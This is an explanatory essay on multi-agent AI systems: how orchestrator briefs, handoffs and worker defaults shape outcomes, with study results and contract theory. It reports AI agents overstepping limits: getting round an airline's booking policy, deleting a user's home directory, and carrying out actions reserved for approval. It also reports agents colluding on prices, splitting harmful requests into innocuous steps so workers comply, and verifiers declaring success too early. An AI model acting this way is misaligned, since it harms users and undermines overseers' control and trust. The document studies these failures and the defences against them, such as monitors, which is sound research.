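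According to Anthropic's description, the prompts also covered who would do what. A rule such as "merge or reject every open change before starting a new one" would have addressed the older models' problem directly. The experiment suggests that a general instruction to cooperate leaves much of the models' behavior to their defaults, but it doesn't show that a specific instruction would do the same.

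### Knowing something and acting on it

Anthropic also tested how agents handle information from other agents, which every orchestrator has to do when it reads a worker's report. In one test, a listener made decisions using reports from four scouts, without being warned that any might be unreliable. One scout lied at a fixed rate. In a route-choosing task, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as that scout's lying rate increased, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

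In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models.

A single agent with all the facts almost always got the answer right, so the difficulty of the decision doesn't explain why the weaker groups failed. Anthropic compares their failures with those of human groups, in which people don't volunteer what only they know or don't press it once a consensus has formed. All the models understood in the abstract that a consensus can be wrong, but they lacked, in Anthropic's words, "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting".

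A worker with the same weakness might find out about the non-refundable deposit and not think it worth mentioning. An instruction to report anything the orchestrator might not know could help, but Anthropic didn't test one.

### Changing the instructions and keeping the model

Instructions can also change results a great deal. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) added a description of a disagreeable personality ("very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on) to the system prompt of every agent in a team. The table shows the results without and with this text. A milestone is a step towards finishing the task, as judged by another model.

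| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 40% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% throughout |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

In bargaining, the added text almost eliminated deals, whichever model was used. In research, it reduced the number of milestones GPT-4o reached by two-thirds but did not reduce Claude's. In coding, only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code has to follow formal rules however rudely the agents discuss it, while a research proposal does not.

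No sensible orchestrator would write a brief like that, and these models are old. The study is still useful because it shows that the effect of an instruction depended on both the task and the model. When the researchers used more neutral wording, they found that part of the effect came from the negative words themselves, and the rest varied by model.

Developers also can't assume that a group rule that improves one model's behaviour will improve another's. In experiments with people, contributions to a common fund rise when players can pay to punish those who contribute too little. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that this rule lowered contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible.

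Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a more ordinary example. In a simulated airline, the policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings, but the model found ways round it to help customers, such as cancelling a booking and making a new one. It stopped when Anthropic added a sentence or two saying that the policy was meant to prevent changes by any route. The addition overrode the default, but Anthropic knew what to write only because it had already seen the loophole.

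Instructions also determine where workers look. Anthropic had Mythos Preview agents search open-source software for security flaws. Agents working independently in assigned areas found 21 flaws. A swarm of 45 agents that could choose where to look found 266, but used about four times as many tokens. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within the assigned areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. They had only 12 flaws in common. A swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws, but the gap between the models probably reflects skill more than inclination.

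### When many workers share a default

A company that runs a hundred worker agents will often use the same model for all of them. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents in a swarm each had to create something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

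Nobody minds if two branches have the same name, since an agent can rename one. Shared defaults matter more when they're wrong. Suppose 100 workers meet the same gap, and each has a 5% chance of guessing wrongly:

| | Workers err independently | Workers share one default |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that nobody errs | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that all 100 err | practically zero | 5% |

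The average number of mistakes is the same, but independent workers regularly make a few, while workers with a shared default usually make none and occasionally all fail together. Which is worse depends on the job. If a hundred workers each book one dinner and all make the same mistake, it is at least easy to notice and fix. But if they all delete the wrong backup, there may be nothing left to restore from.

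A shared default causes a shared error only if the right answer is also the same for everyone. Suppose all 100 workers pay deposits and 5% of their managers object. The workers will make about five mistakes, scattered among unconnected managers. If all the managers work for one company that forbids deposits, all 100 bookings will be wrong.

Real models fall somewhere between the two columns. If ρ is the average correlation between workers' errors (0 when they err independently, 1 when they always err together), then n workers provide only as much independent judgement as

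n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this correlation on 50 forecasting questions. It averaged 0.68 among agents running the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2%).

With the same correlation, 100 agents would be worth less than 1.5 independent forecasters, and adding more agents would never raise that above 1.5, because errors the agents share don't average out. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) derives a similar result for agents whose actions feed back into a shared environment, such as a market.

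This weakens the common safeguard of giving several workers the same question and trusting the answer most of them return. Mixing models helps only to a degree. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A choice that is harmless when one agent makes it can cause problems when every agent does. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. In a pricing game, agents each trying to maximise profit agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's public prices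 to the penny.

Models seem to be particularly bad at deliberately acting differently from one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models were much better than people at choosing the same action as others, but much worse at choosing different ones. An orchestrator that wants five approaches to a problem should therefore probably name the five approaches in its briefs instead of asking five workers to be original.

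Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. Different briefs add to that variety. But if an orchestrator leaves the £40 limit out of every brief, all its workers will be missing the same information, and if they run the same model, they will probably make up for it in the same way.

### Organisation or disposition?

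The same model can behave differently when a job is split among several agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy had to write a business proposal. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or individual. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from lending, and according to its data, poorer customers and some minority groups were the most profitable because they paid more fees and took longer to repay. The other two tasks were for a software team. In one, the team had to build a news recommender, and misinformation attracted more views. In the other, it had to build a system for deciding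 which patients to treat for sepsis on a tight budget.

A model graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The software was scored on how it performed when run. The table shows how much higher or lower organisations scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
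|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations were better at business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks, but those refusals explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap there. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38.

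The Opus 4.1 results suggest that organisation was the cause, since the model was the same on both sides. In the transcripts, a manager agent split the task into parts, and constraints that it didn't write into a part tended to disappear. Agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections or web searches contributed without raising ethical concerns. When other agents objected, their colleagues ignored them and stopped including them in emails. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy with different sizes, structures and roles. These variations made little difference, so dividing the job at all seems to have mattered more than how it was divided.

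But with Opus 4.5 in the same kinds of organisation, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings. Organisation alone can't explain that. Most plausibly, organisation and disposition both matter, because dividing a job changes which dispositions affect the result. A single agent sees the whole request and can refuse it, while in a team the result depends on what an agent does when it is given one harmless-looking part or when a colleague ignores its objection.

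On the consultancy tasks, the two models' ethics scores didn't differ significantly when each worked alone, so testing them that way would have given little warning of how differently they behaved in a team. But on the news recommender, Opus 4.5 scored better on ethics both alone and in a team, by the same margin.

Shen and colleagues found no overall gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, but these results do little to settle the question. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send the other agents emails in the right format.

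A worker's disposition also has limits. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studied a system in which GPT-5 gave instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which operated a computer. When GPT-5 divided a harmful task into very small steps, an instruction might be as short as "type username", and even a careful worker could find nothing in that to object to. Even GPT-5, which had the full request, was more likely to reject a harmful task when it delegated in larger pieces.

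### Swapping only the worker

The main weakness of all this evidence is that experimenters, not orchestrators, wrote most of the instructions. For example, Anthropic's researchers gave three agents incompatible jobs to observe a conflict. An orchestrator omits different details from a brief than an experimenter does, and it may add its own, as GPT-5 did when it misidentified a novel as a song.

In the software half of Shen and colleagues' study, an agent acting as project manager wrote the workers' assignments. But the researchers switched both the manager and the workers from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 at the same time. Opus 4.5 may have done better on sepsis because the manager wrote better assignments, because the workers were more careful, or both.

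Some studies have kept the same orchestrator writing the briefs and changed only the workers. In Anthropic's test of difficult searches, a Claude Opus 4.5 orchestrator scored 87.0% with Haiku 4.5 workers, 85.4% with Sonnet 4.5 workers and 92.3% with Opus 4.5 workers. Replacing the orchestrator had a larger effect. With Sonnet 4.5 workers, the score fell from 85.4% to 66.5% when Sonnet 4.5 replaced Opus 4.5 as the orchestrator.

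*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that worker size had an even smaller effect in Qwen3 models. On GAIA, an orchestrator that reasoned before acting scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% with small, medium and large workers. Without that reasoning, it scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%, so the workers mattered more when the planning was worse. In *AOrchestra* (2026), accuracy fell from 80.0% to 57.0% when a weaker orchestrator directed the same worker. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) found that a capable manager could more than double a small worker's success rate, though stronger workers generally helped too.

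These results suggest that a developer with a limited budget should usually spend it on the orchestrator. They provide much less evidence about defaults, because the tests score whether a worker finds the correct answer and don't measure whether it would pay a deposit or exceed its authority.

The briefs in these studies also weren't identical for each worker, since an orchestrator can change its later briefs after reading the first reports. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, avoided this by giving six models identical handoffs written by GPT-4.1. Their 739 tasks tested whether the receiving model kept to earlier decisions, accounted for new facts and avoided repeating finished work. With a structured handoff, the share of tasks where a model met every requirement ranged from 36.5% for Kimi K2 to 52.1% for GPT-5.4.

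GPT-5.4 scored 44.7% when it received the last part of the conversation instead of the structured handoff, and 57.9% when it received the whole history. Changing what GPT-5.4 received therefore moved the result by up to 13 points, compared with up to 16 points for changing the model. The tasks were synthetic and had set answers, so the results still mostly measure ability.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, came closer to testing dispositions by giving six models 49 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Each model acted as an orchestrator, which could refuse a request or pass some version of it to a worker that saw only the orchestrator's instructions. The worker was normally the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delegated 14 of the requests, and its worker fully carried out 2 of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 delegated 44, and its worker fully carried out 38.

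The study also shows how much the orchestrator can change a worker's behaviour. GPT-5 fully complied with 11 of the 49 requests when it worked alone. As a worker under another GPT-5, it carried out 18, and under a more permissive orchestrator it carried out 30. Part of that rise may have come from the worker receiving more of the requests.

These numbers may overstate the harm. Ying and colleagues counted a task as fully executed if the worker did everything in the instruction it received. As orchestrator, GPT-5 usually rewrote requests to remove the harmful part, and it passed on the original intent in only 1 of 49 cases. The researchers argue that the rewriting was often incomplete, but some of those 18 instructions may have been harmless by the time the worker saw them. The researchers also wrote the orchestrator's system prompt to pressure it to finish.

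No published study appears to have isolated the effect of models' defaults on how they handle gaps in instructions. To do so, researchers would have to collect briefs from orchestrators doing ordinary work, give each one to several models in identical workspaces, and record whether each model inferred the missing information, assumed it, asked for it or stopped. They could then fill the gaps in the briefs and run the same models again. If the models behaved differently with the original briefs but alike with the fuller ones, the difference would have come from their defaults.

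Researchers would also need to run all the models at about the same time. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), how often one commercial model gave to a partner it knew nothing about rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, under the same model name. The direction of several effects was more stable, so a finding that one kind of brief makes a model more cautious may stay accurate longer than a measurement of how cautious it is. A developer who chose a worker for its defaults would need to keep checking them.

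## Fuller briefs and structured task formats

Instead of repeatedly measuring a worker agent's defaults, a developer can try to reduce how much depends on them. For example, if the brief for a team dinner specifies whether to pay deposits, the worker's inclination to pay them doesn't matter. The options range from adding a few required fields to removing the worker entirely.

### Required fields

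After its workers researched the wrong semiconductor shortage, Anthropic told the lead agent to put four things in every brief: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. For the dinner, such a brief might read:

- Objective: a table for six near the office, Friday at 7.
- Output format: the confirmation number, the price per head and any conditions on the booking.
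- Tools and sources: the reservation tool.
- Boundaries: no more than £40 a head. Don't commit any money in advance without checking.

To fill in the boundaries, the orchestrator has to look for limits in its conversation with the manager, so it is more likely to pass on the £40 limit. The rule about money also covers the deposit, which nobody had thought of. The orchestrator only had to foresee that the job might involve spending money, which is a good reply to the complaint that no brief can foresee everything.

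The output format helps in another way. If the worker has to report the conditions on the booking, the orchestrator learns about choices the worker might otherwise leave out and can still reverse some of them.

But a program can check only that a field contains text, not that the text is right, so "Boundaries: none" would pass even if the task had boundaries. Orchestrators in AppSci-Bench had a "context" field to fill in and still left out details the worker needed. A narrower field such as "spending limit" would probably work better, but someone has to know in advance that the job needs one.

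### Specifying the whole worker

In *AOrchestra*, the orchestrator defines a new worker for every subtask as Φ = (I, C, T, M), where I is the instruction (including what counts as success), C is the context, T is the set of tools and M is the model that runs the worker. The orchestrator can only create a worker or give the final answer, so it has to delegate tasks such as searching the web or running commands through those four fields.

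Software enforces the tools field, so limits set there hold whatever the worker would do by default. But these limits are crude, since a worker without a payment tool couldn't pay even a deposit that the manager had approved.

The researchers tested the context field on 50 questions from GAIA, keeping the worker's model, tools and system prompt the same. Workers that got only an instruction scored 86%, and workers that inherited the orchestrator's entire context scored 84%. When the orchestrator selected the relevant parts, workers scored 96%. The gain may be smaller, because the paper's breakdown by difficulty implies overall scores of 84%, 84% and 92%, respectively, a gain of four questions.

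All three versions used the same fields, so the experiment supports choosing the contents of a brief carefully but doesn't test whether fields work better than free text. The workers may also have had more information than their briefs contained, since the worker prompt that the researchers published for GAIA includes the user's original question "for reference". This would let a worker notice some of what the orchestrator left out.

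A brief with more fields also gives the orchestrator more chances to make mistakes. In one task, the system had to count how many of the twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art had a visible hand. The orchestrator's first brief suggested catalogue numbers that belonged to unrelated drawings. This did no lasting harm because the worker could see that the numbers were wrong and reported it. In its second brief, the orchestrator told the next worker not to use them. The system reached the right answer on its tenth attempt, at a cost of about $3.

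Orchestrators can learn to fill in the fields better. The same researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 2,000 examples of a stronger model's delegation, and its accuracy on GAIA as an orchestrator rose from 57.0% to 68.5%. Better briefs probably account for only part of that gain, since the trained model also made 56% more attempts. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the approach answered 80.0% of questions correctly, compared with 49.1% for a simple single agent, but it cost $0.79 per question instead of $0.07.

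### Delegating only what can be checked

In February 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter rule called "contract-first decomposition", under which an orchestrator delegates a task only if someone can verify the result.

To follow the rule, the orchestrator has to decide how to check the work before it writes the brief, which helps it find gaps. The date, the number of seats and the price per head are easy to check against a booking confirmation, so a £48 menu would fail. "Somewhere with a nice atmosphere" is harder to check, so the orchestrator would have to replace it with something checkable, such as a minimum review score, or leave the choice to the manager.

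Because this check runs on finished work, it comes too late to affect the deposit. It also covers only what somebody thought to include. An orchestrator that left the vegetarian guests out of the brief would probably leave them out of the check too.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that an agent dedicated to verification does well across many kinds of task, because it can test a finished product without knowing how another agent built it. Its main failure is to declare success after one or two tests pass. Anthropic recommends telling the verifier to run the complete test suite and to try inputs that ought to fail. A verifier therefore also needs a full brief, since it tends to take shortcuts without one.

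### Free text, JSON and checked lists

Chen and colleagues compared different forms of handoff on synthetic office decisions, such as granting access to IT systems or approving spending. Each request mixed two mandatory requirements with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. Only the orchestrator read the request. It wrote a handoff for two workers, which proposed settings, and for a third agent, which made the final decision.

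The handoff took one of three forms:

- Free text: a plain summary of the requirements and preferences.
- JSON, a text format with labelled fields: a separate entry for each requirement, with its wording and the settings it mentions.
- Checked list: an exact quotation of each requirement, with a condition that a program can test, such as "these two settings add up to no more than 5".

With the checked list, the program discarded any entry whose quotation wasn't in the request. It then tested the final decision against the remaining conditions, allowed one correction and withheld the decision if it still failed.

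These are the results for a small model, Qwen3-8B, with no adversary. In the last column, another model first shortened the handoff to at most 120 words, as a system might do to save space.

| Form of handoff | Broke a requirement | Met every requirement | No decision | Broke a requirement after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| JSON | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
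| JSON, with a model checking the decision | 18.8% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| Checked list | 14.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% | 14.6% |
| Checked list with the correct requirements supplied | 0.0% | 60.4% | 39.6% | 0.0% |

JSON alone helped little. Workers given JSON broke a requirement in 27 of 48 tasks, compared with 30 for free text, although JSON worked better when the handoff was short. Checking helped much more, but mainly by withholding bad decisions. Before any correction, 64.6% of the decisions made from checked lists broke a requirement. Checking is a big improvement if a person can deal with the withheld decisions, but it doesn't make the brief complete enough for the worker to get the job right.

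The advantage disappeared with two other models. Without an adversary, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 2.8% of tasks with JSON and 11.1% with a checked list. For gemma-4-12b, the figures were 8.3% and 16.7%. Chen and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance, and each difference was three tasks out of 36. Checked lists also led to fewer correct decisions. For gpt-oss-20b, the share fell from 97.2% to 63.9%, partly because the orchestrator produced no usable list in 8 of the 36 tasks.

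The remaining errors arose when the orchestrator extracted the requirements. If it recorded a requirement wrongly, the program enforced the wrong one. Qwen3-8B's most common error was listing a preference as mandatory, which accounted for 54 of the 139 entries that passed the program's first checks. When the researchers supplied the correct requirements, Qwen3-8B never committed a decision that broke one. Similarly, in tests with an attacker, a cryptographic signature protected the list in transit but not against text planted before the orchestrator wrote it.

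Chen and colleagues also tested a program that checked the list itself. It searched the request for words of obligation, such as "must" or "never", and stopped the task if the list didn't cover every sentence containing one. Together with a few related checks, this cut broken requirements to zero for two of the models and from 11.1% to 2.8% for the third. The checks also blocked between 11% and 46% of ordinary requests, though some of those would have gone wrong anyway. The researchers drew some of the word lists from the same stock sentences that appeared in the tasks, so they regard the result as a best case. The program could miss a requirement that uses none of the obvious words, such as "keep it to £40 a head".

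The tasks were also designed so that the choice that best satisfied the preferences always broke the requirement, which made an agent that lost the requirement likely to break it. In ordinary work, forgetting a requirement will often do no harm, so failure rates are probably lower.

### Explicit wording and correct fields

Plain sentences can work very well if they are explicit. Wang and colleagues gave agents handoffs containing a private fact, such as someone's medical appointment, and asked them to write something for people who weren't supposed to know it. The handoffs differed only in how they restricted the fact. The table shows how many of 48 outputs revealed it.

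| What the handoff said about the fact | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| Use discretion | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| Please consider not disclosing it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| It is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Do not disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A second scoring method, which also counted paraphrases, found more leaks but the same pattern. Leaks fell most when the instruction changed from "use discretion" to "please consider not disclosing it", which is still polite and optional but names the action to avoid. An orchestrator that writes "be sensible about the cost" will probably achieve little, while "please try not to go over £40" may work nearly as well as an order.

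In the first row, where nothing in the handoff restricted the fact, all three models usually disclosed it. When the researchers reviewed 40 handoffs written without any mention of privacy, only 3 included a restriction that the writer had added on its own. Neither agent's default reliably protected the information on these tasks, but one clear sentence restricting it almost always did.

Longer handoffs also keep more of the restrictions. Wang and colleagues scored how well restrictions survived on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means all survived word for word. GPT-5-mini scored 0.95 in ordinary handoffs, 0.92 with a limit of 40 words and 0.69 with a limit of 25. The other two models scored lower at all three lengths. The facts needed for the task scored at least 0.97 throughout. Very short briefs can therefore lose restrictions while keeping the task facts, and for some models an extra 15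 words removes most of that risk.

According to Chen and colleagues, Wang's team found that typed JSON, in which each field has a fixed kind of content, didn't consistently beat free text, but a field listing who was allowed to see each fact did reduce leaks. When the researchers filled in this field correctly, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing, and Qwen3-32B leaked in 4 of 48 cases. When they reversed the permissions, leaks returned to 44, 38 and 35, the same numbers as with no restriction.

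Fewer wrong labels led to proportionately fewer leaks. With 5% of the labels wrong, the first two models leaked in 2 and 3 cases, and with 30% wrong they leaked in 11 and 15. In ordinary work, an orchestrator would have to fill in this field, and if it misjudged who should know about an appointment, the worker would follow the wrong list.

### Going back to the original request

A system can avoid some of these mistakes by not relying on the orchestrator's account of what the user wants. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder and a worker deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorised.

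Xu and colleagues wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparation and reserves certain actions for later approval. In one, the agents may check pending vendor payments and draft a batch but must not issue any, though they have the tools to do all three.

On average across five models, a single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, an orchestrator directly supervising two workers in 2.7%, and a hierarchy with three levels of supervisors in 19.8%. The hierarchies also finished more of the work, so developers have a reason to use them. More than 70% of the restrictions that were lost disappeared at the first handoff, although every user had stated them explicitly.

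The researchers then tried two ways of preserving the restrictions. In the first, a separate agent read only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It wrote a rule for every tool, stating what the tool could be used for and whether the agents could use it immediately, after approval or not at all. A monitor compared every tool call with those rules, regardless of the worker's brief. In the second, the rules were passed down the hierarchy with the briefs, and each agent could tighten but not loosen them.

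Xu and colleagues found that going back to the request reduced unauthorised actions for all six combinations of models they tested. It lowered the share of tasks completed by only 1.6 percentage points overall and used 7% to 19% more tokens. Passing the rules down eliminated unauthorised actions but lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Orchestrators couldn't predict what their workers would need, so they made the rules too strict, and the monitor blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the job required.

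This is the best evidence for the counterargument, because it doesn't depend on the orchestrator writing a good brief. In the dinner example, the separate agent would read the manager's own message and could put her £40 limit into the rule for the booking tool. Then even a worker that hadn't been told about the limit couldn't book the £48 menu.

The deposit is harder to handle, because the separate agent has to write a rule for the payment tool and the manager's message doesn't mention paying in advance. "After approval" would be a sensible choice, and it would make the worker wait whatever the worker's default. But the separate agent would be using its own judgement, so its default would replace the worker's. Xu and colleagues didn't test cases like this, since their users always stated what was off limits. Their experiment also approved every request for confirmation automatically, so the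 small loss of completed work doesn't account for time spent waiting for a person.

When nothing preserves the restriction, whether a system carries out a reserved action can depend heavily on the worker. In the same study, Xu and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of hierarchies with either Sol or the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano as the workers. The restriction weakened or vanished about equally often, in 47% of runs with Sol workers and 51% with Nano workers. But the systems with Sol workers carried out a reserved action in 1.0% of tasks, compared with 24.9% for those with Nano workers.

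That comes close to a direct test of defaults, because the lead agent was the same and the workers behaved very differently once the restriction was lost. The briefs weren't identical, though, and the depth of the hierarchy also mattered. When Sol briefed the workers directly, the rates were 0% and 2.7%, and they diverged widely only when there were more layers in between. In the runs that went back to the user's request, the restriction was lost only about 1% of the time with either kind of worker, so the outcome depended far less on the workers' restraint.

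### How many failures start with the specification

If most failures come from poor specifications, better ones should prevent most failures. The usual evidence is MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, summarise its results. Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of seven agent frameworks at work on coding, mathematics and general tasks, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

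- Problems in the system's design, such as ambiguous specifications, unclear roles and missing constraints.
- Misalignment between agents, such as breakdowns in communication and conflicting objectives.
- Gaps in verification, such as inadequate checks on the output.

They traced 79% of the failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying models. Fuller briefs and clearer roles would mainly address the specification failures, so they could prevent less than that 79%. The systems also ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger orchestrators released since then are better at passing on the information they have.

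A more basic problem with using such counts against the argument about defaults is that a failure of this kind usually needs both a gap in the brief and a bad choice about how to fill it. If the booking worker pays a deposit that the manager didn't want, one analyst could blame the brief for not mentioning deposits, and another could blame the worker for spending money without asking. The mistake would have been prevented if the brief had covered deposits or if the worker had asked first. A count can therefore reasonably attribute the failure to the specification without showing that a better default would have made no difference.

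Comparisons between arrangements of agents have a similar weakness. Ao and colleagues, cited by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, argue that most such comparisons can't separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of giving some agents more information. *AOrchestra*'s lead over simpler systems is open to this objection, because its workers had context selected for them and many more attempts.

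Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 forecasting questions, using the same model, tools and prompt template for each. No difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, though a larger sample might reveal one. Still, one would expect this result if a good structure helps mainly by getting the right information to the right agent.

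### Doing the job without workers

Using a single agent avoids handoff losses entirely. Anthropic advises developers to start with one agent and add others only when they have evidence that it helps. It has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then find that a better prompt for one agent did just as well. In its tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

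Anthropic explains that developers often divide a job by type of work when they should divide it by the information each part needs. An agent that writes a feature already knows why it made each decision, so it should write the tests too. A separate tester would have to get those reasons from a brief. Research into Asian and European markets can be split between agents because neither part depends on the other.

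By this standard, the assistant that spoke to the manager should book the team dinner itself, because it knows about the £40 limit and could use the reservation tool. It would still face the deposit, and its own default would determine whether it paid. But it could ask the manager directly, which Claude Code's workers normally can't do.

A single agent can still mishandle information it has. Wang and colleagues gave one agent the full original conversation, including explicit restrictions on the private facts. GPT-5-mini revealed them in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 11. When a handoff included the private fact with an explicit restriction, the counts fell to 2 and 1. The restriction may have been easier to overlook in a long conversation than in a short, clear brief. Xu and colleagues' single agents rarely overstepped, but they completed 77% to 94% of the tasks, depending on the model,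 while the hierarchies averaged 97%.

Anthropic still recommends using several agents in three situations: when one part of a job would fill the context window with irrelevant material, when parts can run in parallel, and when one agent would otherwise have too many tools, often 20 or more. It expects these thresholds to change as models improve, and says better ways of condensing a long conversation already let one agent work for longer. A search across hundreds of sources or a large body of code may still need many workers, and an orchestrator has to write a brief for each.

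## What a specification cannot settle in advance

The main reply to the counterargument is that an orchestrator can fill in every field of a good format and still leave some decisions open, however carefully it writes the brief. Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem in contracts for decades, and their work helps distinguish the gaps that better drafting could close from those it couldn't.

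### Why people write incomplete contracts

A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. Its example is a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

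They collect several reasons for such omissions from the economic literature, including these:

- Foresight: the parties can't think of everything that might happen.
- Cost: working out terms for unlikely events takes more effort than it's worth.
- Description: the parties can't put some conditions into unambiguous words.
- Verification: a court couldn't check some conditions at a reasonable cost.
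- Timing: the parties expect to know more later and would rather decide then.

The restaurant's deposit is hard to foresee, and "somewhere with a nice atmosphere" is hard to describe precisely. Even if the manager foresaw the deposit, she might not want to decide in advance, because whether £120 is worth risking depends on which restaurant asks for it. Better drafting can save much of the effort of writing a specification, since a model writes quickly, but it helps much less when a decision depends on information that doesn't exist yet.

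If a contract doesn't settle a question, someone still has to decide it. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Oliver Hart recalled starting by asking why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. He and Sanford Grossman answered that ownership matters because contracts have gaps. The owner of an asset has what they called the residual right of control, which ProMarket explains as the right to decide about the asset in every situation the contract doesn't cover.

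The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised an objection that, according to VoxEU, led Hart to change his research agenda. They argued, roughly, that the parties don't have to describe every event in advance if they can agree on a procedure that gets each of them to reveal the relevant facts afterwards. The objection also applies to briefs, where a rule such as "check before committing any money" establishes who will decide without fixing the decision in advance.

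### The robot and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to the reward functions that score an AI system's actions during training. A designer can't write a reward function that scores actions correctly in every situation, for much the same reasons that people can't write a complete contract.

In an example from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and gets a reward for each one. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot loses no reward by knocking the vase over, so it doesn't change course. A human mover paid by the box would walk round the vase, even if the contract didn't mention it.

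Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to what lawyers call implied terms, obligations that courts and customs supply when the parties haven't written them down. The mover knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed, and she can predict how other people would judge her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need a similar connection to norms outside the system's own instructions.

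They don't think designers can supply this by programming in a list of values. The rule "Don't break things" is wrong if the mover's boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but it may be right after all if those patients believe that breaking the vase will anger the gods and make them less likely to recover. The mover has to work out which norm applies in her situation.

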